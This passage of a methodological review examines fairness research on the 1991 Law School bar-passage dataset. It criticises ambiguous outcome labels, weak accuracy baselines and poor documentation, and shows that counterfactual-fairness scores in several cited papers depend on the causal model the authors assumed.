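The file's rates are close to Wightman's for the first attempt, and they suggest that the file leaves out students who never sat the examination rather than counting them as failures. By Clydesdale's count, only 83 per cent of white entrants graduated and passed. Anyone with another copy of the data can quickly make the same check.

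The racial gap in the data depends heavily on whether the label is first-attempt or eventual bar passage. White examinees' pass rate was 30.5 percentage points higher than Black examinees' at the first attempt, but 19.1 points higher in the end. About 2,290 of the 20,798 students in the survey's file failed the first time, and at Wightman's eventual rate only about 1,080 would count as failures. Under either label, a predictor has few failures to learn from, and fewer still within each racial group.

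### Why accuracy is a weak measure here

A model that predicts "pass" for everybody has an accuracy equal to the pass rate. An accuracy of 92 per cent would therefore be slightly better than predicting "pass" for everybody if the label records the first attempt, but worse if it records the final result.

Predicting "pass" for everyone also satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and counterfactual fairness perfectly, because the prediction never changes. A method can therefore appear both fair and highly accurate simply by predicting failure less often. Readers cannot tell whether this has happened unless the paper reports how many failures the method still detects.

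High accuracy can mean little on this dataset. The survey's baseline, a logistic regression, was right for 90.7 per cent of students, less than two percentage points better than predicting "pass" for everybody. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of passes and the share of failures predicted correctly, was 62.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for predicting "pass" for everybody.

| Actual result | White students predicted correctly | Non-white students predicted correctly |
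|---|---|---|
| Passed | 99.6% | 91.0% |
| Failed | 10.6% | 52.5% |

The regression missed nearly nine in ten of the white students who failed. Among students who passed, it wrongly predicted failure for 9 per cent of the non-white students and less than 0.5 per cent of the white students. If a law school used such forecasts to decide whom to admit, the wrong predictions of failure would mostly harm non-white students.

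Accuracies from different Law School files are not comparable. The table lists three of them alongside the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

| Source | Forecast | Accuracy | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* | Passing the bar | 90.7% | 89% |
| Balunović and colleagues | The SEAPHE label | 86.4% | 74% |
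| Chhikara and colleagues | Acceptance | 59.3% | 50% |

Balunović and colleagues' figure is for an ordinary neural network, before they apply their fairness method. Chhikara and colleagues gave the language models applicants in batches of 12, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected applicants from each racial group, so giving every applicant the same answer would be right half the time. Their figure is the average for the most accurate of three models when told to follow a definition of group fairness. The survey's regression has the highest accuracy of the three papers, but it improves the least on giving every applicant the same answer.

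### Descriptions that do not fit the data

Papers often call the 1991 students applicants, although all of them had already enrolled. qeML labels its copy as admissions data, and the survey describes the file as law school admission records. In most papers this is only loose wording, but it can affect an argument.

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combine two older tests. Applied to law schools, the combined test would indicate discrimination against a group if schools admitted its members at a lower rate and those admitted did better than other students. Gaebler and Goel prove that the test is reliable if one group's share of the people being judged rises or falls steadily with their chance of success. They find that this condition holds approximately in all four datasets they check. One of these is Wightman's, where they describe the outcome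 as the likelihood that law school applicants will pass the bar.

The condition concerns everyone a school makes a decision about, but Wightman's data cover only enrolled students. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge the general problem, noting that lenders see repayment only from people who received loans. They also ran simulations to show that the test tolerates moderate violations. Still, their law school result is evidence about enrolled students, and admission could have changed the pattern they were checking for.

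In *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?*, Liu, Deho and colleagues (2025) do not make clear which outcome they use. They compare programs that generate artificial student records, and state that they use Kusner and colleagues' processed file, with 21,792 students. Kusner and colleagues predicted FYA, but this paper gives the target as passing or failing "first year bar exams". The students took the bar exam after graduating, so the phrase may mean the first attempt at the bar, or first-year grades divided into pass and fail. The file may also contain a bar result that Kusner and colleagues did not use, in which case only the wording is wrong. These possibilities have different baselines, so it is hard to judge whether a given accuracy is good.

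### Documentation and consent

Fabris and colleagues call the general problem "documentation debt". Some datasets have poor documentation, and others have good documentation that does not reach their users. Their example of the second case is a set of German credit records. Many papers use sex as the protected attribute in these records, although existing documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from the file.

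Wightman's report on the Law School data explains the sample, the clusters, the grades and the bar results, but the files circulate without it. Fabris and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 226 datasets and received corrections or comments from 79 people who had created or knew them. They prepared full documentation only for the three most used datasets, so the Law School data have just a short entry. The entry gives bar passage as the machine learning task, though the uses it lists include Kusner and colleagues' paper and several others on fair regression, which predicts a number rather than a yes or no. Someone who relied on the entry would not learn that grades are the predicted outcome in much of the causal research.

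Fabris and colleagues also examine consent across datasets, but their description of this one, like those by Do and colleagues and qeML, does not mention the release form that students in the 1991 study signed or discuss whether it covered public copies for unrelated research. This matters in practice because the longer files combine race, sex and family income or year of birth with details of the school and the student's class rank. Project SEAPHE took more care to make individuals harder to identify, merging students with others where fewer than five enrolled students shared the same school, race, year and sex.

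### What a paper needs to report

For a result on these data to be comparable with another, a paper needs to state:

- where the file came from, and when the people in it applied or enrolled;
- how many rows it had before and after cleaning, and whether the researchers dropped students without a bar result;
- the exact outcome, which may be FYA, cumulative grades, a first or eventual bar pass, or admission;
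- which racial groups it compares, and which ones it merged;
- which columns the predictor used;
- how the researchers divided the data for training and testing, and how well a constant forecast does on the same test set.

The row count alone is a poor way to tell whether two papers use the same data, since a file of 20,798 students with a bar result could easily be mistaken for one of 20,715 students with a grade average. Kusner and colleagues report the number of students, the outcome, the columns and the split into training and test sets, but not the error from predicting the same value for every student.

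## What accuracy and fairness scores on the benchmark show

Kusner and colleagues compared four predictors with one another, but not with a predictor that gives every student the same first-year average (FYA). Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023) include that comparison in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*. They used 20,412 white, Black and Asian students, treated race as the only protected attribute and averaged each result over ten runs.

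### How much accuracy is at stake

| Predictor | RMSE | Squared error | Reduction from the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0% |
| Full (LSAT, UGPA and race) | 0.896 | 0.803 | 11.4% |
| Unaware (LSAT and UGPA) | 0.909 | 0.826 | 8.8% |
| Level 2 fair predictor | 0.932 | 0.869 | 4.2% |
| CLAIRE, Ma and colleagues' own method | 0.909 | 0.826 | 8.8% |

The last column compares squared errors. For the full predictor, the squared error falls from 0.906 (0.952²) to 0.803 (0.896²), a reduction of 11.4 per cent.

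Even the full predictor leaves nearly nine-tenths of the variation in FYA unexplained. The Council's studies found a correlation of 0.49 between FYA and the two entry scores together, which would explain 24 per cent of the variation. The predictor probably does worse on the benchmark because the dataset pools students from many schools, each of which graded only its own students.

The Level 2 predictor loses nearly two-thirds of the full predictor's improvement over the constant. Its RMSE is only 4 per cent higher than the full predictor's because the full predictor is itself only slightly more accurate than the constant. Kusner and colleagues described a loss of about that size as small.

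The choice of error measure matters too. Ma and colleagues also report the mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors without squaring them. It is 0.772 for the constant, 0.723 for the full predictor and 0.738 for the Level 2 predictor. By this measure, the Level 2 predictor keeps about 70 per cent of the full predictor's improvement over the constant. The measures probably differ because the fair forecasts are far off for a small number of students. Removing the effect of race raises the forecasts of Black students well above the grades they received, and squaring gives those errors extra weight.

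Someone who thinks the grades are biased would not count every gap between predicted and actual grades as a mistake. Intended departures from biased grades raise RMSE just as ordinary inaccuracy does, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

### Grading a method with its own causal model

Ma and colleagues measure unfairness by how much the forecasts change when students' race changes. The constant forecast never changes, so it scores a perfect 0. A more complicated method can improve on it only in accuracy, and on these data the room for improvement is narrow, from 0.952 to 0.896.

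One of the two measures is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the forecasts in one distribution would have to move to match another. It is 65.7 for the full predictor, 10.1 for the unaware predictor and 0.019 for both the Level 2 predictor and the version of CLAIRE in the table. FYA has a total range of less than seven, so the larger figures cannot be in FYA units and are useful only for ranking the methods.

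No dataset records what a Black student would have scored if white. Ma and colleagues therefore treated the Level 2 model as true, much as Kusner and colleagues had in their audit. They held each student's inferred knowledge fixed, changed the student's race, drew new LSAT and UGPA scores from the model, and compared each predictor's forecasts for each pair of races.

The Level 2 predictor bases its predictions on the same inferred knowledge that this test holds fixed, so it would score almost perfectly even if the causal model were badly wrong about American law students.

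An error can cancel out in the additive Level 3 model. The model attributes the whole 8.11-point LSAT gap between white and Black students to race. If race lowers Black students' scores by only 4 points (an invented figure) and the rest of the gap has other sources, such as admissions decisions, the Black student with a score of 35 would have scored 39 as a white student.

| Version of the student | LSAT | Group average subtracted | Residual used in the forecast |
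|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Black student | 35 | 29.39 | 5.61 |
| White counterpart generated by the model | 43.11 | 37.50 | 5.61 |
| White counterpart if the true effect is 4 points | 39 | 37.50 | 1.50 |

The student would have received a lower forecast if they were white. A test that uses the generated counterpart finds no unfairness because it relies on the same wrong figure as the forecast.

Redrawing the graph can also make a method look fairer. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the arrow from the protected attribute to the outcome with a hidden variable that affects both. In the paper's linear example, changing the attribute shifts the outcome by a fixed amount under the old graph but not under the new one. But the hidden variable still carries information about the attribute, so predictions based on it could count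 as fair and still differ greatly between Black and white students.

### Why CLAIRE's results are hard to reconcile

CLAIRE is designed for cases where the causal graph is unknown. One neural network compresses a student's LSAT, UGPA and FYA into a short code, with a penalty if the code reveals race. It then uses that code to reconstruct the student's record for each race. A second network learns to predict FYA while making similar predictions for the original and reconstructed records.

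Another penalty discourages the second network from using relationships that differ between racial groups. It relies on the assumption that the direct causes of FYA predict it the same way in every group. This assumption fails in the Level 2 model used to evaluate CLAIRE, because race also directly affects FYA in that model.

CLAIRE appears to be as accurate as the unaware predictor and as fair as the Level 2 predictor, but it probably is not both. A forecast that is counterfactually fair under the Level 2 model should have about the same average in every racial group, by the theorem that Rosenblatt and Witter proved and Silva accepted. It therefore cannot predict any of the differences in average FYA between groups.

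Kusner and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much error that adds. Squared error rose by 0.081, from 0.762 for their full predictor to 0.843 for their Level 3 predictor, which is the full predictor without its race and sex components. Adding that increase to the full predictor's squared error of 0.803 in Ma and colleagues' sample gives an RMSE of 0.940, and adding half of it gives 0.918. The Level 2 predictor's RMSE of 0.932 is within this range, but CLAIRE's 0.909 is below it.

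CLAIRE's average forecasts for real students probably differ by race, but this is not proven because the two samples differ. If the forecasts do differ, a fairness score based on generated students did not detect a gap that a simple comparison of group averages would reveal.

### Changing the source of the counterfactuals

In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) tested the same methods with two ways of generating counterfactual students. They used data on 21,790 students and treated sex as the protected attribute, so the forecasts could use race.

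The proposed method averages each student's record with its counterfactual version. In the additive model for race, the Black student with a score of 35 has a counterfactual score of 43.11 as a white student, and the average is about 39.1. Starting from the white version gives the same two scores to average, so the prediction does not change with race.

The average also equals the student's residual, 5.61, plus the midpoint of the two group averages. So with additive equations and two groups, it adds no information beyond what the Level 3 predictor already uses. Any gain in accuracy must come from more complicated equations, or from information lost when a network infers the background terms.

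The two generators are neural networks called CVAE and DCEVAE. In CVAE, a single hidden source influences race, the entry scores and FYA. DCEVAE has one hidden source for race and another for the entry scores, and both influence FYA. If those two sources were fully independent, race and LSAT scores would be unrelated, but they are clearly related among these students.

The table gives the mean squared error (MSE) and the total effect, which is the average size of the change in a student's forecast when the student's sex changes.

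| Method | MSE, CVAE | Total effect, CVAE | MSE, DCEVAE | Total effect, DCEVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.866 | 0.135 | 0.868 | 0.134 |
| Background terms only | 0.890 | 0 | 0.878 | 0 |
| Training on added counterfactual students | 0.889 | 0.234 | 0.878 | 0.176 |
| Penalty when forecasts change with sex | 0.862 | 0.104 | 0.870 | 0.099 |
| Averaging | 0.869 | 0.066 | 0.869 | 0.108 |

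With CVAE, the averaging method's total effect is 36 per cent lower than the penalty method's. With DCEVAE it is 9 per cent higher, and Zuo and colleagues describe the two methods as similar. The real student data are the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the CVAE results would judge the averaging method clearly better.

Zuo and colleagues prove that averaging gives perfect counterfactual fairness, but the method's total effect is not zero with either generator. The proof assumes that reversing a counterfactual change returns exactly the original student. Neural networks probably do this only approximately, so the guarantee does not fully apply to the method as implemented.

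Readers can safely compare the MSEs with one another but not with those from other papers. An MSE of 0.866 equals an RMSE of 0.931, much higher than the RMSE of 0.873 that Kusner and colleagues got from the same columns and number of students. Either rescaled grades or an RMSE labelled as an MSE would explain the difference.

### The optimal transport results

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* also changes the source of the estimated background trait, but uses race as the protected attribute. Its method corrects an existing forecast in three steps.

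1. Sort students into intervals by estimated knowledge.
2. Within an interval, find the student's percentile among the forecasts for their own racial group.
3. Replace the forecast with the average of the two groups' forecasts at that percentile, weighted by group size.

Suppose Black students make up 6 per cent of the sample and white students 94 per cent, and the 70th percentile of forecasts in one interval is −0.5 for Black students and 0.3 for white students. Students at that percentile in either group receive a forecast of 0.06 × (−0.5) + 0.94 × 0.3, or about 0.25. Rosenblatt and Witter's percentile rule is similar but compares students without first sorting them by knowledge.

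The paper reports that this method's error is 1.054 times that of an uncorrected model, compared with 1.086 times for Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 predictor. The corresponding RMSEs are 0.908 and 0.936. The uncorrected model uses squares and products of its inputs, and the sample contains only white and Black students. The 0.908 is therefore not comparable with CLAIRE's 0.909, which comes from a sample that includes Asian students.

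According to the appendix, the estimate of each student's knowledge uses FYA as well as the entry scores, but a school has no FYA for an applicant. If the estimates for the test students used FYA, the errors would be too low. The Level 2 predictor's error of 0.936 matches the one in the replication of Kusner and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that any such effect was small.

Unfairness, again as a ratio to the uncorrected model, was 0.009 for the new method and 0.088 for a method that equalises forecasts between the racial groups without considering knowledge. The second figure is a reduction of 91 per cent, although the paper describes it as a failure to reduce unfairness. Equalising forecasts without a causal model achieved most of the causal method's reduction, much as Rosenblatt and Witter would expect.

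That result depends heavily on how the researchers estimate knowledge. The table gives unfairness relative to the uncorrected model, and its last row comes from a separate set of runs.

| Source of the knowledge estimate | Level 2 predictor | Equal forecasts across groups | Optimal transport method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model | 0.0015 | 0.088 | 0.009 |
| Neural network | 0.40 | 16.6 | 0.20 |
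| Neural network penalised for encoding race | 0.0003 | 0.43 | 0.014 |

The method in the third column does not use estimated knowledge to make its correction, yet it appears to remove most of the unfairness in the first row and to multiply it in the second. The second row's ratio of 16.6 exaggerates the change because the uncorrected model's unfairness was only 0.0005, but the two rows still support opposite conclusions about whether the correction helps.

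The ordinary network's estimate of knowledge contains a lot of information about race, so comparing students with the same estimate hides much of the racial gap. In that setting, the optimal transport method left 77 per cent of the original difference between the groups' forecasts.

Changing the fairness measure can have a similar effect. The method is designed to give Black and white students with the same knowledge the same distribution of forecasts, which still allows an individual's forecast to change with race. In a separate test, those individual changes averaged 0.136 before the correction and 0.148 after it. A rival method trained to remove them reduced the average to 0.000 but had a higher error.

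### When students respond to a forecast

All of these scores concern the forecast itself. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens afterwards, using law students as an example and sex as the protected attribute. It assumes that people try to improve whatever would raise their forecast. Its standard requires a person's later outcome, rather than the forecast, to be the same as if the person had belonged to the other group.

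A counterfactually fair forecast generally cannot meet this standard. Suppose a student's outcome is 1 and would have been 2 had the student belonged to the other group. Both versions of the student receive the same forecast and respond in the same way, so their outcomes remain unequal. Zuo, Xie and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the protected attribute already affects the outcome and a person's response depends only on the background terms and the forecast.

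Their alternative gives the version with the lower outcome a stronger incentive to improve. The forecast includes the square of the other version's outcome, scaled so that each version improves by the amount of the other's outcome. In the example, the student's outcome rises from 1 to 3 and the counterfactual version's rises from 2 to 3. The two versions receive different forecasts, so this method does not meet the original standard of counterfactual fairness.

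In a test on 1,000 simulated people, the new method reduced the average gap between real and counterfactual outcomes from 1.296 to zero, while an ordinary predictor and a counterfactually fair one left it unchanged. The new method's mean squared error was 0.064, compared with 0.036 for the ordinary predictor and 0.520 for the counterfactually fair one.

The perfect result follows from the theorem, because the people were simulated from the model that the theorem assumes and responded exactly as it requires. Researchers would have to measure how real students respond to forecasts, and they can't do that with the 1991 records because the study gave students no such forecasts.

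### Experiments in which the truth is known

Testing methods under a shared causal model is still useful because it shows whether an algorithm works as claimed when its assumptions hold. Kusner and colleagues defended their own experiment on these grounds. Such a test can also reveal a fault, as when the averaging method did not reach the zero that its theorem guaranteed.

A 2025 position paper on causal machine learning called for rigorous synthetic experiments, which use artificial data. The case for them is especially strong in counterfactual fairness, because researchers who create artificial people can also create their counterfactual versions. They can then give a method the wrong causal graph and measure how much worse it performs, which is impossible with the law school records.

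Ma and colleagues did this with four artificial groups that made up 50, 40, 5 and 5 per cent of the data. In one test, they gave Kusner and colleagues' method a graph that wrongly treated a consequence of the outcome as one of its causes. This lowered the method's RMSE from 1.34 to 1.30, so a researcher choosing between the two graphs by accuracy would have picked the wrong one. But it also raised the method's unfairness, measured by the Wasserstein distance, from 3.07 to 3.79.

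In another test, the graph left out an arrow from group membership to a feature. Unfairness rose from 1.10 to 1.24 between the two large groups, but from 2.55 to 3.62 between the largest group and one of the small ones. The missing effect was stronger in the small groups, and such an effect is easy to miss when a model is fitted mostly to large groups. This matters for law school data in which about 6 per cent of students are Black.

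Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN, their network that needs no causal graph, on 600 artificial datasets of six kinds. In 40 per cent of the datasets, any rival that beat FairPFN on accuracy or fairness did worse on the other. The average effect of the protected attribute that remained in FairPFN's predictions was generally between −0.2 and 0.2 on the probability scale, and the largest errors were mostly in datasets of fewer than 250 people.

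FairPFN's average effect on the law school data is below 0.01. That looks better than these results but is weaker evidence, because it relies on counterfactual students generated from an assumed graph. The artificial datasets contained the true counterfactuals, although all six kinds of dataset matched the assumptions behind the network's training.

Artificial data can also show which kinds of error increase unfairness. When *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* added random noise to the hidden trait, unfairness stayed below 0.05. When the trait instead absorbed information from features influenced by the protected attribute, unfairness rose in proportion to the amount absorbed, then levelled off. An estimate of a law student's knowledge could have this second kind of error if it retained some of race's effect on LSAT scores.

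### Three claims that a score might support

A good fairness score on the law school data can be taken as evidence for quite different claims.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm works as designed | Tests on artificial data with known counterfactuals, including cases where the assumptions fail | Fairly good for some methods |
| The predictor is fair under a stated causal model | Counterfactual students generated from that model | Good for the Level 2 predictor, doubtful for CLAIRE |
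| The predictor is fair to real applicants | Evidence that the causal model is right about applicants | None |

The second claim is useful to a law school that already accepts the causal model. It has to include the model's name, because the optimal transport results show that the same correction can look fair under one estimate of knowledge and unfair under another.

A better score does not support the third claim, because reducing a total effect from 0.10 to 0.01 on generated students makes the forecasts agree more closely with the assumed model whether or not that model is correct. A school would learn more from evidence about the assumptions, such as a trial measuring the effect of better teaching on LSAT scores. But such a trial would estimate only an average effect, and counterfactual fairness concerns each applicant.
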